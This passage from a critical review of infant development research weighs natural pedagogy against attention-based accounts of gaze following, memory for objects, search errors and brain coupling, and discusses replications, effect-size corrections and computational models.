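Csibra, Senju and three colleagues posted a reply on the journal's website within a month. The journal later removed it without telling them, and a research blog republished it the following year in *For the record* (Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, 2015). Half of its ten points concern the statistics, beginning with the effect sizes. Szufnarowska and colleagues had reported these as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. When a single group is compared with zero, d is the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of infants. For direct gaze that gives 2.156 ÷ √22, or about 0.46.

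The reply points out that the published figure, 0.94, comes from a different formula, 2t divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (here 21), which is meant for comparing two separate groups. The published effects were therefore more than twice as large as they should have been, and the comparisons between openings seem to contain the same mistake. By the usual labels, only one effect in the paper and its supplement was large and one medium, and neither was for the infants' first look. But the correction doesn't favour eye contact, because the effect of shivering shrinks in proportion, from 0.89 to 0.44, and remains almost as large as that of direct gaze.

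Two of the other statistical points are about presentation. The error bars in the main graph were at most half as long as the reported test results implied, and its legend gave the p-value for nodding as exactly 0.05, while the text gave a slightly higher value. The fifth point concerns the one-tailed tests. Csibra and colleagues note that under the criteria of the 2008 study, only direct gaze would have produced significant gaze following, both against zero and against the condition without a cue, as Senju and Csibra had originally found. This is true, but it proves less than it appears to, because shivering narrowly missed the threshold, direct gaze cleared it by not much more, and Szufnarowska and colleagues reported no test comparing the two.

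The reply also criticises the new study for showing each infant more than one kind of opening. The 2008 study showed each infant only one kind, so that one film couldn't affect responses to the next. In the new study, an infant who had just seen a woman make eye contact might still have expected communication when the next woman shivered. This is possible, but the expectation should also have carried over to the films without a cue, and the infants didn't follow gaze in those.

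Csibra and colleagues have an explanation for that too. When the woman did nothing, the infants spent at least a quarter of a second less looking at her head, so they were more likely to miss the turn. This explanation is probably right, and it undermines the no-cue condition as evidence for anything. But it helps their own theory less, since the other infants didn't need to be addressed if they followed simply because they were watching when the head turned.

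They are more convincing about the cartoon. It covered the woman's head, so infants who watched it were looking where her head would turn. If its disappearance had confused them, it should also have confused the infants in the second experiment, who saw the same cartoon vanish but followed her gaze after a friendly "Hello". The cartoon might still have made infants somewhat less likely to follow her gaze, with the greeting making up for it.

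Csibra and colleagues' remaining two points concern the word "attention". If it means looking at the woman's head, the 2008 study had already measured it and found no difference between the groups. If it means an inner state, Szufnarowska and colleagues needed a way to detect that state other than by whether infants follow gaze. Otherwise "attention-grabbing" just describes whatever makes infants follow gaze. Csibra and colleagues were also surprised that a computer model by Jochen Triesch and others was cited as support for an attention mechanism, because the model contains none and uses "attention" only for where infants and caregivers look.

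### Infants who followed without any cue

Gustaf Gredebäck, Kim Astor and Christine Fawcett published a larger test in 2018. Gredebäck and Fawcett had worked on the shivering study, and the new design addressed the objection about carry-over by showing each of 94 six-month-olds only one kind of opening. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, report that gaze following did not differ between infants who saw eye contact, shivering or no cue. All three groups followed gaze. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, note that the larger sample could detect weaker effects than the earlier studies could. That may be why infants followed gaze without a cue in this study but not in the 2014 one.

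The result was also hard to reconcile with the attention account, because the infants looked longer at the shivering woman than at either of the others but were no more likely to follow her gaze.

A defender of natural pedagogy could try to explain the shivering result by supposing that infants take a strange movement as an attempt to get their attention. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025) interprets the earlier findings in roughly this way, as evidence that people's actions can seem communicative without being conventional signals. But this explanation does not work when the woman merely looks down and then turns to a toy, because an infant could not mistake those movements for a greeting.

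The claim that six-month-olds follow gaze only when someone has addressed them is false, or at least unreliable. Senju himself has since moved away from it, co-authoring the 2020 paper in which Ishikawa and colleagues write that gaze following is "not fully dependent" on a preceding ostensive signal.

The weaker claim, that ostensive cues make following more likely, has not been refuted. Infants followed more after eye contact than after a cartoon, more after infant-directed speech than after flat speech, and, in the shivering study, more after direct gaze than after no cue, even by the stricter test. *The development of social learning*, a 2024 review, makes the weaker claim, that eye contact facilitates gaze following. The 2018 study found no such advantage, but an experiment can miss a modest difference between groups, especially when infants in all of them follow fairly well.

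Natural pedagogy and the attention account differ on whether eye contact helps more than other lively actions, and the evidence on this is less clear. Neither of the shivering studies found an advantage for eye contact, but an experiment with ten-month-olds did. As Ishikawa and colleagues describe it, the infants saw eye contact, shivering or no cue while the experimenters recorded their heart rate, the independent measure that Csibra and colleagues had asked for. Eye contact raised the infants' heart rate, and they followed gaze more often than chance only after eye contact, although they looked at the actor's face equally long in every condition.

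Infants whose hearts beat faster while the actor was performing were also more likely to follow her gaze afterwards, whether or not she had made eye contact. Arousal statistically accounted for part of the effect of eye contact, but not all of it. This partly supports the attention account, because an aroused infant may follow gaze without supposing that anyone has something to tell her. The results also give natural pedagogy some support, since shivering did not have the same effect as eye contact. However, these infants were ten months old, and the 2018 study found no such contrast in six-month-olds.

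The researchers on each side have so far mostly confirmed their own results. Mikołaj Hernik, who helped write the reply, later replicated the 2008 finding with infants in Vanuatu, and the group that ran the shivering study also ran the 2018 experiment. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists no attempt to repeat the 2018 experiment. A joint study would be more persuasive. Every laboratory would test eye contact, shivering and no cue, and would start the head turn only once the infant is looking at the head.

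### What eleven laboratories replicated

Eleven laboratories in eight countries have jointly run Senju and Csibra's experiment with the original films, but to answer a different question. *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants* (Byers-Heinlein, Tsui and colleagues, 2020) tested whether growing up with two languages makes infants better at following gaze. A bilingual infant hears two words for an apple, so the direction of a speaker's gaze might be more useful to her as a clue to what a word means. The study tested 93 infants aged six to nine months and 229 aged twelve to fifteen months, and found no reliable difference in gaze following between monolingual and bilingual infants.

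The study used only the films with eye contact. The researchers say they left out the condition without it because they were interested in how infants follow gaze in typical situations. The study therefore confirms that infants follow gaze after eye contact, but it did not test whether they need eye contact to do so, and it replicates only half of the 2008 finding.

That half held up well, though the effect was smaller. Among the younger monolingual infants, the first-look effect was 0.79 standard deviations (margin of error 0.28 to 1.29), compared with about 1.3 for the ten infants of 2008, calculated from their test result. The larger study's regression model implies that a monolingual infant of average age for the sample looked first at the right toy about 73 per cent of the time, close to the three out of four in the worked example above. The older monolingual infants also looked at the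 right toy about half a second sooner.

These numbers describe only infants who looked from the face to the toys. Following the rule from 2008, Byers-Heinlein and colleagues excluded any infant who did so in fewer than three of the six films. This removed 145 infants, almost a third of those who had met every other requirement. If eye contact also affects whether an infant looks at the toys at all, a score based only on her choice between them will miss that effect. The sample was also Western and probably better off than average. After a decade of such collaborations, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples don't remove the limits of the methods themselves.

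### Following gaze because it pays

If infants can follow gaze without being addressed, something else must explain why they do it. Triesch and his colleagues proposed that they learn to do so from the same kind of lucky accident that Heyes describes. For example, a father turns to look at a cat coming through the door, and his daughter happens to turn the same way and sees it too. After enough of these accidents, she learns to follow his gaze.

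Ishikawa and colleagues worked out a version of this as a computer simulation, using reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever has brought rewards. The simulated infant can either follow the actor's gaze or look at one of two objects at random. She keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth and after every trial moves it slightly towards the reward that option offers:

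new value = old value + 0.005 × (expected reward − old value)

Following gaze always leads to the object the actor is looking at, so its expected reward is 1, while looking at random finds that object half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. The infant's estimates of both rewards start at zero. Its estimate for following gaze rises to 0.005 after one try, about 0.39 after a hundred, and about 0.92 after five hundred. Its estimate for random looking cannot rise above 0.5, so the infant comes to prefer following gaze.

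The model represents ostensive cues by multiplying the expected reward on each trial by a random number between 0.5, for little sign of communicative intent, and 1.5, for a lot. A second number represents the infant's internal state and slows learning when she is inattentive. In the version Ishikawa and colleagues favour, strong cues also improve the internal state, as eye contact had seemed to do in the heart-rate experiment. Learning in this version levels off after roughly 1,750 trials, after which the simulated infant follows gaze about 75 per cent of the time with or without a cue. The researchers suggest this could explain the 2018 result, if those infants had enough experience of other people to follow gaze without a cue.

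This explanation reconciles the experiments neatly, but the simulation assumes much of it. The modellers set the cue to average 1 over many trials, which meant it would change the speed of learning but not the level finally reached. They preferred their third version because a constant internal state seemed unrealistic, and they did not fit any version to data from infants. The heart-rate experiment is also evidence against the explanation. Its infants were ten months old and had four more months of practice than those in the 2018 study, yet they were the ones who followed gaze only after eye contact.

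In Triesch's account the infant is rewarded by seeing something interesting, whereas in the simulation she is rewarded for looking at the same object as somebody else, even if the object is dull. This difference matters because a supporter of natural pedagogy could accept the second kind of reward and say that it evolved to help infants learn from adults.

Learning accounts make predictions that natural pedagogy doesn't. Yukie Nagai and colleagues trained a robot to follow gaze by letting it turn its head and giving it feedback on whether the object had ended up in the middle of its view. The robot, which had no concept of anyone's intentions, learned to follow sideways gaze before gaze up or down, because the images of the experimenter's face varied more from side to side and so provided more information to learn from.

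Silverstein and colleagues tested whether infants learn in the same order. For a second, they showed each infant a photograph of a woman looking straight at the infant, then the same face with only the eyes moved left, right, up or down towards one of four identical objects. Six-month-olds didn't follow her gaze in any direction. Twelve- and eighteen-month-olds followed it sideways but not up or down. When an object simply appeared in one of the four places, the twelve-month-olds looked at it as reliably above and below as to either side, so they had no general trouble looking up or down.

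The result matches the robot's first stage, though even at eighteen months the infants hadn't reached the second. It is weak evidence against natural pedagogy, because even an infant who fully expected the woman to show her something would have to make out which way the eyes were pointing, and small vertical movements may be hard to see. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for simple learning seldom rules out a richer understanding. The six-month-olds' results are more telling, because these infants did not follow the woman's eyes even though she had looked straight at them first. Eye contact wasn't enough when the only clue was the position of the eyes in a still photograph, so the turning head probably explains much of the gaze following seen with the films.

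Some evidence suggests that an infant's own experience with people also affects gaze following. Astor, Lindskog and colleagues (2020), in *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following*, followed 118 infants and found that attachment quality predicted how well they followed gaze at six months, and that mothers' postpartum depression predicted it at ten months. An account based on learning would predict something like this. Natural pedagogy would too, if warmer or less depressed parents address their babies more often, so these correlations can't distinguish between the two accounts.

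At home, infants may have better clues to a parent's attention than the parent's eyes. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* (2025), a study of free play between parents and infants, found that when infants followed a parent's attention to an object, they had looked at the parent's face beforehand less than half the time at fifteen months, and even less often at five months. They may have been following the parent's hands, which move the toys and are usually closer to what the infant is already looking at. In the films, the woman never touches the toys, which stay still, so an infant who relies on hands at home has only her head to go by.

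## Memory and search tests of whether infants generalise what is communicated

Memory tests examine the genericity bias more directly than gaze-following tests do, because an infant may follow an adult's gaze to a toy without learning anything about it. The bias predicts that infants will remember a toy's appearance better, and its location worse, if an adult has addressed them. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested this with 24 nine-month-olds in *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*.

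The infants watched films of a woman and an unfamiliar object out of her reach. In the communicative films, she looked at the infant, waved, said "Hey baby!" in infant-directed speech and pointed at the object. In the other films, she looked only at the object, said "What's this?" in an ordinary adult tone and tried to grasp it. Screens then hid the woman and the object for a few seconds. When the object's screens reopened, the infant saw the same object in the same place, the same object in a new place, or a different object in the same place. The gap between the screens stayed visible throughout, so an object that reappeared on the other side seemed to have got there without crossing the gap.

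After the communicative films, the infants looked longest when the object had been replaced by a different one, and after the other films they looked longest when it had been moved. Psychologists call this opposite pattern a double dissociation. A simple rise in attention could explain better memory for an object's appearance, if appearance is harder to remember than location and so gains more from extra attention, but it can't explain worse memory for location. The two kinds of film may still have drawn attention to different things, since an infant who watches a hand straining towards a place may well remember the place.

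### Two attempts to repeat the result

In 2019, Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues reported two preregistered replications in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*. Pointing had lasted 6.8 seconds in the original films and reaching only 4.5, so they made new films in which the two lasted equally long. They also removed the bars that had kept the original actress from the object, and placed the object out of reach instead.

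The first attempt tested 42 nine-month-olds and yielded usable data from 24. In their first look after the screens opened, the infants looked longer at a new object than at an unchanged one, whichever film they had seen. Only six infants showed the full pattern found in 2008. Nine showed only the part concerning new objects, five showed only the part concerning moved objects, and four showed neither. Chance alone would put an average of six infants in each of these four groups. The films did affect total looking time, but in the wrong direction: after the reaching films, the infants looked less at an object that had moved.

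Csibra then told the replication team about two differences from the original study. Yoon and colleagues had included only infants who watched continuously while the object was hidden, whereas the replication had required them to watch only while the screens were closing. The 2008 paper had also misreported the hiding time as five seconds instead of three. None of the infants in the first replication attempt would have met the original inclusion rule.

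The second attempt corrected both points, added music while the object was hidden and widened the gap between the screens. Silverstein and colleagues tested 79 infants to include 24, mostly because 32 looked away while the object was hidden. First looks showed no effect of the films. To measure how strongly this counted against the original finding, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. It was 4.12 in favour of no effect, though their summary table gives 5. Someone who had thought an effect 50% likely should now consider it about 20% likely.

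The infants in the second attempt looked longer at the screen after the communicative films, regardless of what the screen revealed. The attention account predicts this, but the difference was barely significant and there was no sign of it in the first attempt.

These results weaken the case for a memory bias but do not settle it. In the second attempt, the infants did not reliably notice any change, although other experiments show that even younger babies can remember something about a hidden object for a few seconds. A task that fails to detect memory at all is poorly suited to detecting a bias in it, and Silverstein and colleagues recommend a new method. This problem applies less to the first attempt, in which the infants did notice new objects.

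An eye tracker also recorded where the infants looked during the films. In both attempts they looked more at the woman's face when she was addressing them, and more at her hand when it first reached than when it first pointed. They hardly looked at the object in either case. The films therefore did draw attention to different things, as suspected, but in these experiments the difference in looking did not lead to a difference in memory.

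### Eye contact without pointing

Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura (2016), in *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants*, left out the pointing and reaching. An experimenter sat with each of 28 Japanese infants and looked at an object, and before and after that she looked either at the infant or at the ceiling. Infants who had eye contact with her noticed a new object but not a moved one, while infants without eye contact noticed both. Eye contact thus impaired the infants' memory for location, as natural pedagogy predicts, but there was no sign that it improved their memory for the object.

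A German study found the reverse, with eye contact improving infants' memory for an object but having no clear effect on memory for its location. In *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding*, Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) showed 36 infants silent films of a woman who looked at an object and also either towards the infant or to the side. Each infant saw every combination twice, whereas earlier studies had shown each only once. When the object was new, the infants' first look at it lasted 2.1 seconds on average after eye contact and 1.4 seconds without it. When the object had moved, the first look lasted 1.3 seconds after eye contact and 1.5 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

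This fits the attention account more easily. If nine-month-olds can easily remember a location for three seconds, extra alertness would help them only with the harder task of remembering what the object looked like. Thiele and colleagues did not include a condition with a lively but non-social event, and they suggest that later studies add one.

Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with natural pedagogy. A new group of 36 infants watched two adults who either looked at each other or stood back to back, then turned to look at the object. Neither adult looked at the infant. The results were much the same as before, with first looks at a new object lasting 2.5 seconds when the adults had made eye contact and 1.5 seconds when they had not. Csibra holds that infants can at first recognise only communication that is meant for them. If so, eye contact between the two adults should not have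 affected how long the infants looked.

| Experiment | Infants analysed | Change noticed with communication or eye contact | Change noticed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 24 | new object | new location |
| Okumura and colleagues | 28 | new object | both |
| Silverstein and colleagues, first attempt | 24 | new object | new object |
| Silverstein and colleagues, second attempt | 24 | neither | neither |
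| Thiele and colleagues, infant addressed (first looks) | 36 | both, new object more | both |
| Thiele and colleagues, infant watching others (first looks) | 36 | both, new object more | new location |

In five of the six experiments, infants noticed a new object after communication or eye contact, and Thiele and colleagues consider this finding fairly robust. It is the less informative half of the prediction, because extra attention could also produce it. The loss of memory for location appeared only in the 2008 and 2016 experiments. Two studies of adults also found this loss, but they can't show that the bias is inborn.

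Gergely describes a test of the same trade-off that used number instead of location. Twelve-month-olds watched someone place two or three identical objects behind a screen. Infants she had addressed were better at noticing a change in the objects' appearance and worse at noticing a change in their number. Infants she had not addressed showed the opposite pattern. The genericity bias predicts this result, because the number of objects in a group, like their location, is a poor guide to their kind. But like the original finding, the result comes from the theory's proponents.

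### Searching in the old place

The other well-known evidence comes from the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget made famous. Infants keep searching for a toy at its old hiding place, A, after seeing it hidden at B. The usual explanations are that they can't suppress a previously rewarded reach or can't keep the new location in mind. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, tested whether infants instead mistake the game for a lesson. When the experimenter hid the toy without the usual communicative cues, errors on the B trials fell from 81 to 41 per cent.

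This is a large effect, and a theory based only on memory and self-control would not have predicted it. But an infant choosing at random between two places would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 41 per cent is not much better than guessing. Leaving out the cues seems to have removed the infants' preference for the old place without making them good at finding the toy. Limited memory and self-control presumably account for many of the remaining errors.

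A year later, in the same journal, Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009) offered a simpler explanation. Their *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"* proposed that infants register the hiding place less firmly when a sociable adult hides the toy. They tested this idea on an existing computer model of the task, based on dynamic field theory. The model is a row of simulated neurons that represent the places where the infant might reach. Activity at one place suppresses activity elsewhere until a single peak remains, and the simulated infant reaches there. The model's inputs are the sight of the containers, the sight of the toy going in, and a trace left by earlier reaches. On a B trial, the sight of the toy going into B has to overcome the trace at A.

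Spencer and colleagues represented the adult's behaviour by a single number, the strength of the hiding cue. They set it at 4 when the adult communicated, 7 when she was present but did not communicate, and 8 when the hiding involved no social contact. They also raised the neurons' resting level from −12 to −9, because the original model represented eight-month-olds, and the strength of the containers from 2 to 6, because Topál's hiding places were distinctive buckets. Finally, they let the resting level vary at random to mimic differences between infants. The simulated infants then made errors about as often as the real ones.

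The simulation shows that a weak memory of the new hiding place would be enough to cause the errors. It doesn't show that eye contact and speech weaken that memory, because the modellers built in the weakening by choosing a value of 4 instead of 7 or 8. Their independent evidence for it was the finding by Yoon and colleagues that addressed infants forget locations, which is the less secure half of that study. A more recent experiment also suggests that other people's attention can strengthen memory for a place. Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, found that eight-month-olds, but not twelve-month-olds, expected an object to be where another person had seen it, even when the infants themselves had last seen it elsewhere. But the other person was only watching, not trying to tell the infants anything.

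Natural pedagogy has its own difficulty explaining how infants treat location. Its supporters say that communication led infants in the 2008 memory study to disregard where an object was, and that it leads infants in the search task to learn where a toy belongs. These claims could both be true if repetition makes the difference. A toy that has gone into the same bucket several times may seem to have a regular place, while the infants in the memory study saw each object in one place and only once. But then the theory's supporters should specify how much repetition it takes for a location to count as general knowledge.

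In *Response to comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors"* (Topál, Toth and colleagues, 2009), the original team argued that the model sometimes predicts different behaviour from natural pedagogy and is therefore not a viable alternative. Such a situation is easy to construct. Suppose the adult addresses the infant only while hiding the toy at A. On the pedagogical account, the infant has already been taught, so she should keep searching at A. In the simulation, a weak cue at A would be followed by a strong one at B, so she should mostly search at B. If the adult instead addresses the infant only while hiding the toy at B, the two predictions are reversed.

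### Which effects of eye contact recur

Many more experiments have asked only whether infants remember an object better after a social cue. Michel and Thiele (2025) reviewed two decades of these experiments in *Revisiting the Object-Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*. Typically, an infant sees a person look at an object. After a short break, the object reappears, often next to another one, and the researchers assume that an infant who remembers the first object will look longer at the other.

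The most consistent finding is that from about four months, infants remember an object better if someone's head or eyes have turned towards it. A turning toy car or a blinking light around the object made little or no difference to memory. This counts against the simplest version of the attention account, in which any striking event would improve memory.

Eye contact beforehand has a less consistent effect. In live experiments by Cleveland, Striano and their colleagues, an adult looked back and forth either between the infant and an object or between the ceiling and the object. Eye contact improved memory at seven and nine months, but not at four, five or twelve months. The task may have been too easy for the twelve-month-olds. The lack of an effect at four and five months is harder to reconcile with an inborn readiness to learn from anyone who makes eye contact, unless the task was too fast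 for such young infants.

Other work with nine-month-olds gave mixed results. When mothers introduced an object in their own way, infants remembered it no better or worse whether the mothers used eye contact, infant-directed speech and the infant's name or none of these. In a series of screen experiments by Okumura's group, infants followed a woman's gaze to an object after she had only looked at them, but they remembered the object only if she had also spoken to them in infant-directed speech. Infants can evidently follow a gaze without learning from it, so the gaze-following experiments can't replace tests of learning.

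Michel and Thiele also found that how long infants look at an object poorly predicts whether they will remember it. In several experiments, infants looked at the object equally long with and without eye contact but remembered it better with eye contact. Arousal might still explain this, since an alert infant may take in more in the same time. Another review, *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021), covered 77 articles related to language learning and leaned towards a similar explanation. It concluded that gaze raises infants' arousal, attention and memory more than simpler cues do, and may become truly ostensive only over the first two years. However, it found too few studies comparing gaze directly with non-social cues to draw a firm conclusion.

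The little available evidence suggests that infants' memory in these tests doesn't last beyond the trial. Journals also prefer positive results, so the published experiments probably make the effects look more reliable than they are.

An ostensive cue may also help infants learn to use other signals. In *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014) showed eight-month-olds pairs of identical animated objects in opposite corners of a screen, with a flashing red square around one object in each pair. Each pair had its own sound. For 16 infants, a woman's face first appeared in the middle of the screen, and she said "Hi baby, look at this!" without turning towards either object. The researchers then played a sound while the corners were empty. These infants spent 41 per cent of their looking time on the corner where the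 square had marked the matching object, and 16 per cent on the corner where the identical unmarked object had been.

The face then disappeared permanently and new objects appeared, but the infants kept learning from the square, directing 47 per cent of their looking to the correct corner. Another 16 infants, who never saw the face, looked at the marked objects just as long, but in the second half they divided their looks evenly among the four corners when they heard a sound. A third group of 17 saw two *Sesame Street* puppets talking to each other instead of the woman, and their learning fell between that of the other two groups.

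The groups were small, and the puppets differed from the woman in much more than whether they addressed the infant, so the study can't show which part of her greeting mattered. The difference between the groups was also no longer significant by the second half. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that addressed infants neglect location, because these infants learned where things appear.

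### Remembering better and generalising further

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well an infant remembers one particular object a few seconds after seeing it, whereas natural pedagogy claims that infants generalise what they are taught to other objects. In the example of the unfamiliar container, a child who remembers the squeeze and the quarter turn perfectly may still believe that only this lid needs them. Tests of memory for actions have the same limitation. *The effect of ostensive communication on immediate and delayed memory* (2025) reports that participants who had seen an unfamiliar action once remembered it better if the demonstrator had looked directly at them, but they could have done so without expecting the action to work on anything else.

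Better memory for an object's appearance is not enough to show that a learner has generalised, because it would help her recognise the same object later just as much as it would help her recognise others of its kind. To test generalisation, researchers have to present her with something new and see whether she applies what she was shown.

The search task comes close to this when the experimenter changes the toy. Infants then make fewer errors, which Gergely took as a sign that they had learned something about the first toy. But the drop also shows that they did not extend the lesson to a different toy. If they had concluded that toys of that kind belong in that bucket, they should keep making the error with a second toy that is visibly of the same kind, and stop only when the toy is of a different kind.

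The experiment with the two gadgets provides better evidence. Gergely describes a further version in which a single gadget performed both functions, and the greeted infants still behaved as though there were two. Better memory can't explain this mistake, since an infant who remembered the gadget should have recognised it when it reappeared. The infants seem to have inferred what kind of thing the gadget was from what it did, and to have relied on that inference over what they saw.

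Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, tested whether infants generalise one person's preference to another person. Eighteen-month-olds watched a woman show pleasure at one unfamiliar object and dislike of another, and a different person then asked them for one of the two. If the woman had addressed the infants, they tended to hand over the object she had liked. If she had not addressed them, they showed no such preference with the newcomer, but they did give the woman herself the object she had liked, so they had evidently noticed and remembered her preference. The ostensive cues changed whether they took it as her own taste or as a fact about the object that would hold for anyone.

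## Brain recordings of infants who are being addressed

An infant's brain responds to a cue before she looks at a toy or hands over an object. Brain recordings can detect that response within a fraction of a second, even if she does nothing visible. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the tiny voltage changes that large groups of neurons produce when they are active together. It measures the timing of a brain response much more precisely than its location. Researchers call a speaker's brain and an infant's brain "coupled" if the two signals rise and fall in a consistent relation, or if the speaker's signal helps predict how the infant's will change next. The two brains can affect each other only through what each person sees, hears or feels of the other.

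### A smile after eye contact

In *Early cortical specialization for face-to-face communication in human infants*, Grossmann, Johnson and colleagues (2008) showed four-month-olds animated faces turned slightly to one side. The eyes moved either towards the infant or the same distance away, and about a second later the face raised its eyebrows and smiled. The smile was identical in both versions, so any difference in the infants' response to it had to depend on where the eyes were looking.

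In the first experiment, 12 infants wore headgear that measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light into the head. Blood oxygen increases in active regions. It rose more with eye contact than with averted gaze in two areas on the right side of the brain, one in the temporal lobe and one at the front. Similar areas respond to eye contact in adults. Another 12 infants wore EEG electrodes. Their gamma activity, a fast brain rhythm, was stronger with eye contact than with averted gaze about half a second after the eyes moved, and again after the smile. The infants looked equally long at both versions.

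Grossmann and colleagues concluded that the infants interpreted the smile as a communicative signal and weren't just reacting to a moving face. They have good evidence that the movement alone didn't produce the response. But an infant may enjoy a smile more when it is aimed at her, whether or not she thinks anyone is trying to tell her something. The study also didn't test eye contact without a smile, so some of the later activity could be a continuing response to the eyes, although the pause between the two bursts makes this less likely.

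### Whether a second cue adds anything

If infants recognise ostension as such, a look and a tone of voice should produce some common response, even though they are physically different. Parise and Csibra (2013), in *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants*, showed 18 infants a picture of a woman with her eyes closed. On some trials, she opened her eyes and looked at the infant or to the side. On others, the infants heard the made-up word "toda" in infant-directed speech or in an ordinary adult tone.

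Direct gaze and infant-directed speech both produced more gamma activity over the forehead than the versions they were compared with, and a larger wave over the top of the head about 300 milliseconds after the cue. Parise and Csibra had not predicted this wave but found it by inspecting the recordings, and they warned that it could be a fluke.

A second experiment presented the eyes and the voice together to 18 new infants. The wave was about as large after one ostensive cue as after two, and smaller only when both were missing. If the response reflected general alertness, two cues should have produced a larger wave than one. If infants weighed the cues as an adult might, averted eyes should have cancelled a friendly voice, because the woman could be talking to another baby. Parise and Csibra inferred that five-month-olds treat a signal as either ostensive or not, and that their brains respond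 to it automatically.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gamma response, which they *had* predicted, disappeared in the second experiment. They suggested that it might have come from tiny eye movements, which can produce a similar electrical pattern. If so, the gamma results from 2008 are also in doubt, though the near-infrared results are not. The wave did recur in the new infants, but this doesn't rule out alertness, because the wave may already have reached its maximum after one cue and been unable to grow with a second. A later wave that usually reflects attention is clearer evidence against the attention account, since the ostensive cues didn't affect it in the first experiment. In the second, its pattern was too complicated to interpret.

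Lloyd-Fox and others studied six-month-olds and found that eye contact strengthened the infants' brain responses only when the adult also used infant-directed speech, according to a review of gaze and language by Çetinçelik and colleagues. This is closer to how adults weigh cues, perhaps because the infants in this study were interacting with someone in person.

### Three languages and three pairs of glasses

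None of these experiments tested whether the infants learned anything. Zhang and colleagues did test this, in a *Nature Communications* paper whose results the University of Cambridge announced in July 2026. Infants in Britain and Singapore heard three invented languages, each made up of repeated three-syllable sequences. The same woman spoke all three on a screen, wearing clear glasses for one, partly shaded glasses for another and dark glasses for the third.

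The researchers recorded the woman's brain activity when they filmed her, and later recorded the brain activity of 42 infants aged eight to ten months as the infants listened. She then presented phrases from the three languages along with new made-up words. Infants who had learned a language should look longer when they hear the new words than when they hear its phrases.

The infants learned only the language that the woman had spoken while wearing clear glasses. Their brain activity was synchronized with hers only for that language, and the degree of synchrony predicted learning better than the infants' own brain activity did. They looked at the screen for about the same time whichever glasses she wore. The infants in Singapore looked at her more overall, possibly because her ethnicity was less familiar to them, but the extra looking did not affect their learning.

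These looking times are evidence against the simplest attention account, in which infants learn more because visible eyes keep them watching longer. They do not rule out a difference in alertness, since eye contact in the heart-rate experiment aroused infants without making them look longer. Kaili Clackson, one of the researchers, said that without eye contact the infants seemed attentive but "the information washed over them". That could equally describe a baby who doesn't realise that anyone is addressing her or one whose mind has wandered.

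The dark glasses also hid the woman's eyes, so infants may have learned less because her face looked strange or was hard to read, rather than because she wasn't looking at them. A further version could have the woman wear clear glasses and look past the infant. If infants learned just as well as when she looked at them, seeing her eyes would be enough and being addressed would not matter.

If the infants learned nothing, eye contact itself would matter, but they might still take it only as a sign that something informative was coming, as Csibra concedes. Synchrony between brains can't settle this either, since an infant could follow the woman's speech closely whether it took eye contact only as that sign or as something more.

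### What coupling means when the speaker is a recording

The researchers recorded the woman's brain activity in advance, so it could not have adjusted to the infants. Members of the same group had used this arrangement before. *Speaker gaze increases information coupling between infant and adult brains* (Leong, Byrne and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 17 infants of about eight months who watched a woman sing nursery rhymes on video, and from 19 others who heard her sing in person. She looked either at the infant or 20 degrees to one side. In another version of the video, her head was turned away but her eyes were on the infant.

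Leong and colleagues measured coupling with a method based on prediction. In its simplest form, it estimates two weights:

infant's signal now = a × infant's recent signal + b × woman's recent signal + error

If b is reliably different from zero, the woman's recent signal helps to predict the infant's, even after accounting for the infant's own recent signal. The full method does this separately for different brain rhythms. Researchers call the result the woman's influence on the infant, but the influence is statistical and may not be causal. For example, if two strangers in different houses are listening to the same song and one radio runs slightly behind the other, the brain activity of the person who hears each beat first could help to predict the other's, even though neither person affects the other.

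The woman on film is in a similar position to the first listener. Her brain was active as she produced her voice and facial movements, and the infant's brain responded to them later. We would therefore expect some coupling between their brain activity, but this does not explain why the coupling should depend on where she looks.

The woman's influence on the infants was stronger when she looked at them, both on video and in person, and even when her head was turned away. The infants looked at her for equally long in the conditions that Leong and colleagues compared. Their brains also followed the changing loudness of the singing equally well, so better tracking of the sound doesn't seem to explain the difference. Unexpectedly, coupling in one range of brain rhythms was strongest when the woman looked at the infant with her head turned. Leong and colleagues suggested that the turned head made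 her gaze seem more deliberate, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

When she sang in person, the infants' signals also predicted hers, and did so more strongly during eye contact. This may mean that she and the infants were adapting to each other. But she could also see less of the infant when she looked to the side, which alone could have weakened her response. On video, the infants' signals did not predict hers, as expected with a recording.

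To check that the coupling wasn't accidental, Leong and colleagues matched moments in each infant's recording with the wrong moments in the woman's. The real coupling was stronger than the coupling between these mismatched moments. *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, a 2024 simulation study, gives a reason for caution about such checks. Changing what two simulated brains were processing hardly reduced their synchrony if the timing stayed the same, whereas changing the timing had a large effect. The 2017 check therefore shows that the infants' brain activity was aligned in time with the woman's, but not that they took in what she was singing. In the experiment with the glasses, the learning test, not the coupling, provides the evidence that infants took anything in.

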